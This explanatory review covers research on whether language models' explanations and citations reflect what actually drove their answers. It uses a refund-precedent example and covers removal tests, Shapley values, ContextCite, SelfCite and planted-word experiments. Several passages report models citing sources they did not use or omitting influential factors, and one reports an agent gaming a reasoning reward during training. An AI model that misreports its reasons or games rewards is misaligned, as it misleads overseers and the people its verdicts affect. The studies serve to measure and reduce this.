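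One question concerned the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answer. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, even though its effect of 0.32 was the largest of any concept. A legal explanation would show the same pattern if it cited a precedent that had little influence on the verdict and left out one that had a lot.

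Removing and replacing a concept gave different results here too. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked who was incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the GPT models' explanations described the question as ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no clearer. The mention of wealth had evidently contributed to their declining to choose. Swapping the men's wealth instead made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one.

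The method assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Precedents would often cause this problem. For example, changing a past customer's playing time from three hours to 120 hours also turns a reasonable approval into a strange one.

### Checking the measures themselves

These methods all produce a number that is supposed to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. To test whether it does, an experimenter needs explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by changing what a model treats as true, usually with a statement in its prompt.

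One version of the model receives the information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "No, she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first version but unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and its *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does. Ties count as half, so guessing would average 0.5.

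Zaman and Srivastava tested six measures on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. Filler Tokens, which replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and records how far the probability of the model's answer falls, did best overall. It scored between 0.561 and 0.893 and beat chance in every combination of model and task. Each of the other measures scored below 0.5 at least once.

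Filler Tokens is close to a removal test with neutral filler, except that it removes the model's reasoning instead of a precedent, so two of the findings seem useful for tests on precedents. In 12 of 16 comparisons, measures that recorded the change in probability did better than measures that recorded only whether the answer changed. For Filler Tokens on fact-checking with Qwen, the probability measure scored 0.828 and the other scored 0.500, which is no better than guessing. An experimenter who counts only changed verdicts may be discarding most of the evidence, and should use the model's probabilities if she can get them, or estimate them from repeated runs.

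Unnatural edits also add noise. The original Filler Tokens measure replaces every character with three dots, producing a very long row of dots. Replacing the whole text with a single short row gave better scores on three tasks and about the same on the fourth. This suggests replacing a precedent with ordinary prose on an unrelated subject rather than with symbols.

The ranking of the measures is less certain. On analogies, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs. The edits had therefore probably failed, and Zaman and Srivastava call those results unreliable. Their overall conclusion also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier preprint, they reported that all the measures often failed to beat chance and that the most reliable one was based on paraphrasing the model's reasoning. They counted ties as failures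 in the preprint, which explains some of the difference. The score of one measure that ties on nearly every pair rose from 0.013 to 0.501 on fact-checking with Qwen.

Zaman and Srivastava's testbed works only for measures that can score an existing explanation. It can't evaluate Matton and colleagues' method, which collects new explanations after each edit. A removal test that fixes the cited case in advance needs no new explanations, so the testbed could in principle evaluate one, but Zaman and Srivastava did not include any.

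## The view that influence is shared among several sources

Removing one precedent at a time can miss precedents that mattered. Suppose a shop's archive holds two past refunds, A and B, and either one is similar enough to a new claim to lead the model to approve it. If the experimenter removes only A, the model still approves the claim because of B, and if she removes only B, it still approves because of A. Read strictly, the removal test implies that neither refund had any effect, but the model would usually have denied the claim if both were removed.

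A precedent is redundant when the model would reach the same verdict without it, using another source or its own knowledge. Redundancy is probably common among retrieved precedents, because the search picks cases that resemble the same claim and so tend to resemble each other. The three Steam cases, for example, were near-copies with the same decision line. Anyone who thinks influence can be shared will therefore accept some citations that fail a removal test, provided the cited case influenced the verdict as part of a group.

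### Two fires and two precedents

Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The house would still have burned down if either fire had been absent, so by this test neither fire counts as a cause.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution in the 1980s, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In his NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were enough to burn the house without the second fire, but the timber and wind alone would not have been. The first fire is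 therefore a cause, and the same argument works for the second.

The test applies to precedents if we define "enough" for a verdict that varies from run to run. Suppose the model approves the refund with probability 0.2 when it sees neither precedent, and 0.9 when it sees A, B or both. If "enough" means an approval rate of at least 0.8, the request and the rules are not enough on their own but are enough with either A or B, so both precedents pass the test.

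NESS gives only a yes or a no. For an amount, researchers often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players. Imagine adding the precedents to the prompt one by one, in every possible order. A precedent's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the probability of the verdict when its turn comes:

φ(*c*) = average over all orders of [P(*v* | *x*, *S* and *c*) − P(*v* | *x*, *S*)]

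Here *S* is the set of precedents that came before *c* in the order. Two precedents, A and B, have only two possible orders. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, an increase of 0.7. If A comes second, it adds nothing. A's average contribution is therefore 0.35, and B's is also 0.35 by the same reasoning.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the idea to documents and lists four conditions that uniquely determine this rule. The shares must add up to the whole effect (here 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7), documents that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a document that never adds anything must get zero. The fourth condition is more technical and concerns adding two games together. One-at-a-time removal fails the first condition, since its two zeros don't add up to 0.7.

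The Shapley value has a weakness of its own, which shows up when one varies the example.

| | Either case is enough | The effects add up | Both cases are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| With A only, or B only | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An operator who wants to know what will happen if she deletes case A needs the removal row. She can't learn this from the Shapley value, because it is the same in all three columns.

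Shares also shrink as duplicates multiply. If ten past refunds would each be enough on their own, each has a Shapley value of 0.07. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* counts this as an advantage because it aims to pay people for their documents and reward original ones. But it can mislead an auditor, because a share of 0.07 might belong to a case that hardly matters or to one of ten cases that together decide the verdict.

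The four probabilities in the first column also cannot show which case the model used. It may have used both, or it may have relied on A alone and would have used B only if A had been missing. In the second situation, B is like a fire that arrives after another fire has already burned the house down. Wright would not call the later fire a cause. The approval rates would be the same in both situations, so removal tests and Shapley values would also give the same results.

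### Estimating influence without trying every combination

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the approval rate for every subset of the precedents. Two precedents have only four subsets, but the sixteen that Lu and colleagues retrieve for each post have 65,536. At 20 runs per subset, one verdict would require about 1.3 million runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact computation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

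*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that needs much less computation, but it measures the sources' support for an answer rather than their influence on it. A language model first scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer. The value of a set of sources for a key point depends on the best score in the set, so computing the exact Shapley values takes only sorting and arithmetic. The method does not test whether removing a source changes the answer, so two good precedents would share the credit for a point even if the model had ignored both when answering.

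Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate influence from a small number of random deletions. Their method is a form of context attribution, which means scoring how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output. They developed it for ordinary documents and usually score single sentences, but a precedent could take the place of a sentence. It works as follows:

1. Take the model's original response and delete a random selection of the sources, keeping each with probability one half.
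2. Compute the probability that the model would give the original response from the reduced prompt. The model doesn't need to write a new one.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with different random selections.
4. Convert each probability *p* to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value, and fit a linear model that predicts it from which sources were present.
5. Use the weight of each source in that linear model as its score.

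The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, and it explains why 32 deletions were enough for one text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with removing one sentence at a time, with attention weights, and with measures based on gradients or similarity of meaning. They used two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. ContextCite matched or beat the others at finding sentences whose joint removal made the response less likely.

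In the example with two precedents, random deletion finds the influence that single removal misses, because both precedents are absent from about a quarter of the reduced prompts. Fitting the linear model to the four combinations, without LASSO's shrinking of weights towards zero, gives A and B equal positive weights. But the model fits poorly. It predicts an approval rate of 0.96 with both precedents present and 0.79 with A removed, while the actual rate is 0.9 in both cases.

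The method breaks down with more duplicates. Ten interchangeable precedents are all absent from only one random prompt in 1,024, so 32 deletions have about a 3 per cent chance of producing such a prompt. In the other 97 per cent of attempts, the approval rate never moves and every precedent gets a weight near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to hold out a few deletions to test the linear model's predictions, but those deletions would almost never remove all ten precedents either.

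They also describe a problem that matters for any model that explains itself before deciding. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from its own previous sentence. Likewise, a model might write that a past customer got a refund for the same lost feature, and then write "APPROVE". A tester who deletes the precedent but keeps the written reasons will find that the verdict hardly depends on the precedent. The tester should score the reasons and the verdict together, or have the model write both again.

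Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to improve the citations themselves. They remove all the cited sentences together, so duplicates don't hide each other as long as the model cites them all. Write *r* for a statement, *C* for everything in the prompt and *E* for the sentences that the model cites for *r*. Then:

- necessity = log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)
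- sufficiency = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*)
- reward = necessity + sufficiency = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

If the model cites both A and B for its approval, the reward is log(0.9) − log(0.2), or about 1.5. If it cites only A, the reward is log(0.9) − log(0.9), which is zero, because B still produces the approval. A model trained on this reward would learn to cite every precedent that was enough for the verdict, as someone who believes in shared influence would want. It could also learn to pad its citations, since adding an irrelevant third case leaves the reward at 1.5. Chuang and colleagues limit the length of citations for this reason. They also add random citations to some training examples so that the longer list isn't always the preferred one. Without the random citations, precision on one dataset fell from 82.3 to 62.9 per cent.

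Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations for each statement by an 8-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest reward. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, this raised the F1 score for citations from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the reward and then sampling again raised it to 79.1. But the F1 score is based on GPT-4o's judgment of whether the cited sentences support the statement. The result shows that sources the model depends on also tend to support what it wrote. Chuang and colleagues did not test influence separately, so the size of any gain in faithfulness is unknown.

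### How often redundancy hides a source

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem in long documents with charts and tables, such as financial reports. A report might show a figure in a chart on page 7 and repeat it in a sentence on page 34. In one benchmark, 19.5 per cent of the test questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the place that the benchmark's makers had marked as the source. (A language model did the labelling. Two human reviewers who checked a sample mostly found copies that it had missed, so the true share may be nearer a third.)

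They then gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the fact, and covered parts of the pages with grey boxes. Of the questions a model had answered correctly, it still answered 76 to 94 per cent correctly when they covered only the marked source, and 20 to 53 per cent when they covered every known copy. For 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the model, covering only the marked source would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. Covering the same area at random changed far fewer answers.

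These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, which the researchers selected because the facts had copies. Two of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, also answered too many comparison questions after the researchers had covered what they took to be the only source. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible elsewhere on the page. Missed copies would make the measured effect too small, so they don't weaken the main finding.

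Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text of these pages. When the fact had copies, the marked source got about a third of the score it got without them, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would. ContextCite split the credit among them, as the arithmetic for two precedents suggests it should, so someone using the ranking to find the most influential passage would have missed the marked source.

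### Cited sources against uncited ones

If influence is spread widely enough, the cited sources might be no more important than the uncited ones. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, in which entities such as people and films are joined by labelled relations and linked to short texts. A language model explored the graph with search tools, then answered a question and cited the entities it had relied on. It typically visited ten to twelve entities and cited about two.

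For each question, the researchers edited the graph and reran the model from the start. In one version they removed every cited entity, and in another they removed the same number of uncited items at random. They used 25 factual questions, after dropping five that the model could answer without documents. They tested a free agent, an agent that had to submit its evidence before its answer, and an agent that could cite only what it had visited.

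| Share of the 25 questions answered correctly | Free agent | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited graph | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| As many uncited items removed at random | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Only the cited entities kept | 68% | 28% | 24% |

The cited sources clearly mattered. Removing random items is a slightly weak comparison, because the agent may never have looked at them. But removing all the entities that the free agent had visited without citing, about ten per question, also did less damage than removing the two it had cited.

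Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the uncited entities also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker. The free agent's drop from 76 to 68 per cent is a difference of two questions out of 25, and removing random items changed 31 per cent of its answers without lowering accuracy. The large drops in the last row arose partly because the agents move through the graph by following links, and nearly all the links were gone. When Terrenzi and colleagues left the graph intact and hid only the texts of uncited entities, accuracy was 72, 60 and 64 per cent. A model that receives all its precedents in one prompt has no graph to navigate, so the result for removing the cited sources seems the most likely to apply to it.

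In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each document in turn and compared the new answer with the original. By their measure, seven uncited documents influenced the answer and one of the two cited documents did not.

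This example is much weaker evidence of shared influence than it appears. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how many words the two answers share. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median of the ten, so about half will pass regardless of the size of the effects. The ten scores averaged 0.97, and since none can exceed 1, the lowest must be at least about 0.65. Removing even the "weak" cited document therefore changed the output a great deal. It seems more likely that the wording of the answer was unstable, or that the comparison went wrong, than that eight documents each controlled a yes-or-no answer about two people. The researchers switched off the removal step when they ran the system on all 7,405 questions, so there is no wider result to compare with this one.

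### When the other source is the model's memory

A precedent can be redundant with what the model learned in training, as well as with another document. If the model approves 90 per cent of the time whether it is given precedent A, precedent B, both or neither, then both precedents have a Shapley value of zero, even if the model read them closely. Researchers can't remove the training to test what effect the precedents would have had without it.

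Abbas and colleagues used their contradiction test to estimate how often a model answers from memory when it has passages to read. Across six small open models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. The models cited a passage for these answers about as often as for their other answers. The four largest models cited a passage for 89 to 100 per cent of their answers from memory.

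Removal scores were poor at picking out those answers, and ContextCite was no better. With 64 random deletions per answer on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Only 35 of that model's answers came from memory, so the uncertainty is wide, from 0.41 to 0.61. ContextCite is also designed to rank passages by how much they contribute, not to decide whether an answer came from the passages at all.

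Abbas and colleagues argue that removal scores are low because deletion doesn't force the model to choose between answers, but redundancy may also be partly responsible. Their own test changed the date in every passage at once, while the removal score deleted only one passage, and the others still contained the same date. Removing all the passages together raised the mean AUROC from 0.61 to 0.70.

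The best scores came from looking at a single token. In a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932", any model could predict many of the tokens, and only the year is uncertain. Abbas and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty about the year without and then with the passages. If ten years seemed equally likely without the passages and one seemed nearly certain with them, the passages probably supplied the year. If the model was already sure of 1932, the passages could add little. The change in uncertainty had a mean AUROC of 0.79.

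But this score mostly reflects what the model knew beforehand. For five of the six models, uncertainty without the passages was about as informative as the change, and uncertainty with the passages was no better than chance. A model can also know an answer without using that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed the altered passages even when it could have answered without them, and on those questions the AUROC fell to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues don't think the score is good enough to use. At best, 45 per cent of the answers it flagged came from memory, so a system that acted on it would question more sound citations than false ones.

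A verdict is in one way easier to study than a date, because the experimenter knows in advance to watch the tokens APPROVE and DENY. But it can still be unclear whether the model only encodes a piece of information or also uses it.

### Removing and reversing whole sets

Someone who thinks that a verdict must depend on the cited case can accept most of this and change the test. Removing precedents one at a time caused the problem, so they remove A and B together, see the approval rate fall from 0.9 to 0.2, and conclude that the verdict depended on the pair. This result is more useful to the operator than two Shapley values of 0.35, because it predicts what happens if the operator deletes both cases. It also fits the customer's position, since to win her appeal she would have to show that her claim differs from both A and B. If she distinguished it from only one, the other would still support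 the verdict.

An experimenter can also reverse the outcomes of all the cited precedents at once, which tests whether the verdict depends on them or on what the model learned in training. Yao and colleagues changed all three decision lines in the Steam prompt together, and changing only one might have had a much smaller effect. In Lu and colleagues' voting system, eleven of sixteen cases counted as votes for "high risk" and five for "mid risk". Without rerunning the search, an experimenter would have to delete six of the eleven to produce a tie, but reversing four would change the verdict. A language model doesn't count votes this way, but its verdict could similarly withstand small edits when most of the precedents agree.

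Testing precedents in combination takes many more runs than testing them individually. Sixteen precedents contain 120 pairs and 560 groups of three. At 20 runs per test, a single refund claim requires 320 runs to test each precedent alone, 2,400 to test every pair and 11,200 to test every group of three. An experimenter can avoid most of these runs by starting with the largest sets. If removing all the approvals leaves the verdict unchanged, she has little reason to test them in pairs, though she may still want to reverse them. If the verdict changes, she can put half of them back and see whether the original verdict returns.

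A researcher can also group the precedents by what they stand for. Yuan and colleagues automated this for repeated facts, using a model that wrote down the fact, searched the document for passages that might contain it and checked each one. Covering everything the model found closed 78 per cent of the gap between covering the marked source and covering every known copy, though the model still missed nearly half of the pages with copies. Covering every block of text that contained the same number or phrase removed more of the correct answers, but it hid three times as much of the page. When the fact had no copy, it also changed 9.5 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 3.3 per cent for the model's selections.

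Redundant precedents would be harder to find than repeated facts. A refund for a removed game mode and a refund for a server that shut down have no figures or phrases in common, yet either might be enough to make the model approve. Only running the model would show that one can replace the other.

Large edits also bring back the problem of side effects. If the experimenter removes eight approvals from a prompt that also contains three denials, the remaining precedents all favor denial, and the new verdict may be due more to those three cases than to the absence of the eight. Replacing the approvals with neutral text leaves the same problem. Removing the denials as well would solve it, but the prompt would then contain no precedents, making it very different from the one that produced the original verdict.

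Even removing the right set of precedents can't show whether the model used A or B. Yuan and colleagues note the same limit for repeated facts.

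## Do models attach citations to answers they have already reached?

Another approach leaves every source in place, unlike removal tests, and checks whether the model will cite an irrelevant document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tried this with ordinary documents in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They suspected that a model sometimes answers from memory and then looks for a document that contains the same words. If so, copying those words into an unrelated document should be enough to get it cited.

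### Planting words from the answer

The model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each one, a search supplied five passages of about 100 tokens. The experiment then had four steps:

1. The model answers and attaches citations to particular words. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
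2. The researchers copy the cited words into a passage that the model did not cite for them. Here they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and put that text in the prompt.
3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same words. In this case, it cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon text.

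They planted words in three kinds of passage, and counted only the runs in which the original words reappeared in the new answer.

| Where the words went | Runs counted | Runs that cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

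Wallat and colleagues summarise this result by saying that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited in the condition where it cited them most often. The share is 39 per cent if all 702 attempts in that condition are counted, including those in which the words did not reappear. Neither figure measures how many of the model's everyday citations are unfaithful, since ordinary documents don't have pieces of the model's answer pasted into them.

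A passage that the model had judged relevant might already have supported the answer. To check, the researchers took the runs that had cited an altered passage and gave the model only that passage. It produced the original words in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of passage, compared with 30 to 41 per cent when it had all the passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim. To the researchers' surprise, the model usually failed to reproduce the words from the original sources too. They think that unstable wording and some unfaithful original citations may explain this.

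### Repeating the experiment with a control

Wallat and colleagues did not report how often the model would have cited each passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment and measured this baseline in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In one of their examples, the model had to say who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the Wikipedia article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

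The questions came from four datasets, about 500 from each. NaturalQuestions (NQ), QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web text. Every sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation, so a planted passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost one. The planted words were always the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same prompt produced the same answer.

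The quantity of interest is the difference that the planted words make:

effect of planting = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero by construction and needs no new runs. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had picked the passage because the original answer did not cite it. In another variant, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. They had to measure the second term for this variant, and the models cited the foreign passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

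The variant that uses a passage already cited for a different sentence shows why the control matters. After planting, the answer cites that passage somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Without planting, it does so in 100 per cent, because the researchers selected passages that the answer cited. The high rate therefore comes from the selection rule, and planting lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points, presumably because editing the prompt changed some answers.

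Counting only the sentence whose words they had planted removes this problem. The base model's results are then as follows.

| Effect of planting, in percentage points | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited retrieved passage | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Passage from a different question | 10.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | 13.0 | 13.0 | 19.7 | 10.6 |

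The bottom row is less reliable because only RAGTruth had many suitable questions. Wallat and colleagues found 55 per cent for the same kind of passage. Their figure doesn't seem to have the selection problem, because they too counted only citations for the planted statement.

Khan and Bhuyan treat the top row as their main result and describe it as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. That figure fits NQ and HAGRID, but the total over all three Wikipedia datasets is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower with the same model and prompt, which is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a fixed property of a model.

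On NQ, which both teams used, planting words in an uncited passage succeeded in 39 per cent of all attempts with Command R+ and 14 per cent with Qwen. The teams also chose the words and passages differently. Command R+ could keep its old citations and add the new one, which may have made the altered passage easier to cite.

### Was the original source unused?

Both teams call the behaviour post-rationalization. That seems mostly fair for the cartoon summary, because the model had named Ledger before the summary mentioned him and so could answer without it.

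But post-rationalization also means that the model reached its answer before it found a source, and the experiment provides little evidence of that. The Ledger article was in the prompt on both runs, so the model could have taken the name from it each time and then chosen which passage to cite by matching words. That would explain why the answer didn't change. It would also make the original citation faithful, since the article both supported the answer and affected it.

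A contradiction test that changed the actor's name throughout the article would help settle this. In Abbas and colleagues' tests of that kind, a Qwen model of the same size usually followed the passages, even on questions it could answer without them. Their questions and prompts were different, but their result makes it likely that many of the moved citations belonged to answers that came from the documents.

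The experiment could also miss unfaithful citations. A model might answer from memory, cite the passage that best supports the answer, and keep citing it after the planting, which would count as a success. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14 per cent.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the moved citations could be a clumsy way of following the prompt, which told the model to answer using only the numbered passages. After the planting, passage 4 contained words from the answer. The Ledger example seems open to this reading, because the cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, and adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end brought it close to stating the answer. The researchers have not checked the moved citations by hand to see how often this happened.

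*How Do LLMs Cite?* offers some evidence from inside a model. It uses activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal values from one run into another to show which parts of the computation affect a particular output. The paper applies this to Llama-3.1-8B, copying values in both directions between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. The output studied is the model's choice between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

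Whether the model cited the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" depended heavily on the word "Uganda" being in both the document and the question. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. When they amplified, by 20 per cent, the parts of the model that promoted citing, more than 90 per cent of the missing citations appeared and the answers barely changed.

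This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, and that a shallow match can trigger a citation. That fits the planting results well, but *How Do LLMs Cite?* doesn't trace how the model arrived at "Kampala", so the document may still have supplied it. The patching experiments also used a single document, so they tested whether the model cites, while planting affects which passage it cites. On harder questions with several documents, amplifying the same parts raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1 to only 2.4 per cent.

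### Training on correct answers

If models choose citations by surface wording, training might fix the problem. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have trained question-answering agents this way, scoring them largely on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. An agent that learned to read its sources more carefully might also cite them better.

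In their main experiment, Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the Qwen model. The training rewards differ a little. Search-R1's training rewards an exact match with the reference answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes one reward for overlap with that answer and another for following the required format.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, add a reward for evidence. Their agent copies out the relevant text it has found, a different model tries to answer from that text alone, and the agent gets a higher reward if this second answer is right. This comes close to testing whether the evidence is sufficient. None of the three rewards depends on which passage a sentence cites.

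The table compares each agent with the base model when the planted words went into an uncited passage. A negative number means the agent's citations moved less often than the base model's.

| Difference from the base model, in percentage points | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

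Only R-Search's increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 4.8 points. It was not significant when the researchers planted words in passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer. Perhaps learning to copy evidence word for word makes an agent more sensitive to matching words, but nobody has tested this.

The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which is half the base model's 14 per cent rate on NQ. It could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. On NQ, the interval for Search-R1 runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points. The RAGTruth intervals are tighter and exclude a fall of more than 0.7 points for any agent, though the base rate there was only 2.9 per cent. Training on correct answers doesn't seem to have solved the problem, but these results don't rule out some effect.

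The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search repeatedly. The researchers gave them five fixed passages and no search tool so that every model would see the same evidence. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the base model, so the two did not answer quite the same questions.

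### Rewarding faithful reasoning

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the reward. Their method, VERITAS, builds on Search-R1, in which the agent alternates between written reasoning and searches before it answers. They measured whether the reasoning after each search used the search results, and whether the final answer followed from the last piece of reasoning.

Agents rewarded only for correct answers often used search results poorly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a language model acting as judge approved only 56 per cent of Search-R1's reasoning steps and 59 per cent of ReSearch's. Adding a reward for correct format to Search-R1 left its average accuracy about the same but made its reasoning worse. The agent tended to search again without discussing the previous results.

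VERITAS keeps the reward for a correct answer, with a weight of 1, and adds one with a weight of 0.05 for reasoning that uses the retrieved text. Because asking a large model to judge every step would have been slow and expensive, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on about 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

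Averaged over seven question sets, the share of reasoning steps that passed rose from 60.8 to 69.7 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 per cent. For these results, the researchers introduced the new reward only after a first pass through the training data. When they instead applied it from the start, the pass rate reached 76.6 per cent but accuracy was only 43.3 per cent, which they interpret as the agent learning to game the reward.

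The improvement in reasoning is less certain than it appears from the figures, because the model that gave the rewards during training also scored the trained agents. An agent could have learned to write what that model scores highly. More importantly for citations, the judge assesses whether the reasoning fits the retrieved text. Nobody changes the text to see whether the reasoning changes, so a model that had already reached its answer could pass by writing a convincing account of its sources. Xu and colleagues did not measure citations.

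Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning their experiment into a reward by planting words during training and penalising the model if its citation moves. This would at least target citations directly, and it needs no judge. But a model might learn to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage, where the researchers always put them, and still cite sources it hadn't used. Chuang and colleagues delete the cited sentences and base the reward on how much the answer's probability drops, which is closer to what a faithful citation requires.

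### From film roles to refund verdicts

None of these experiments involved precedents. Wallat and colleagues mention legal search as an area of concern, but their questions were factual. A comparable test on the Steam refund would take a phrase from the model's stated reason, such as "loss of the advertised mode", and add it to an unrelated past case that the model hadn't cited. If the model then gave the same verdict but cited that case, its choice of precedent would depend partly on wording.

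There is some reason to expect models to cite precedents that did not drive their verdicts. Retrieved precedents tend to resemble one another, and models cited passages containing planted words more often when the passages were on the same subject than when they were unrelated. A customer who argues in her appeal that her case differs from the cited precedent might therefore be addressing the wrong one.

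The control would need more work than in Khan and Bhuyan's main variant, where the control's result of zero depends on the model giving the same answer to the same prompt every time. Yao and colleagues ran their refund experiments at a temperature of 1.0, so the cited case could change between two runs of an identical prompt. An experimenter would have to run the unedited prompt repeatedly and measure how often the model cites the chosen case anyway.

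Other parts of the method do not transfer as well. A cartoon summary is clearly a bad source for the cast of *The Dark Knight*, but whether a past refund supports a new one is often disputed, so a reasonable lawyer might defend a moved citation. A few added words can also change what a precedent stands for. Adding "the customer lost the advertised mode" to a past approval introduces a new fact that the model would be right to consider.

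A changed verdict is also a problem, because the method compares citations for the same answer. Discarding those runs would remove mostly close cases, where a precedent is most likely to matter. When the verdict stays the same, memory is a less obvious explanation than it is for a famous film role. A model can't have memorised the answer to a new refund claim, but it may generally favour customers or reach the same result from the written policy.

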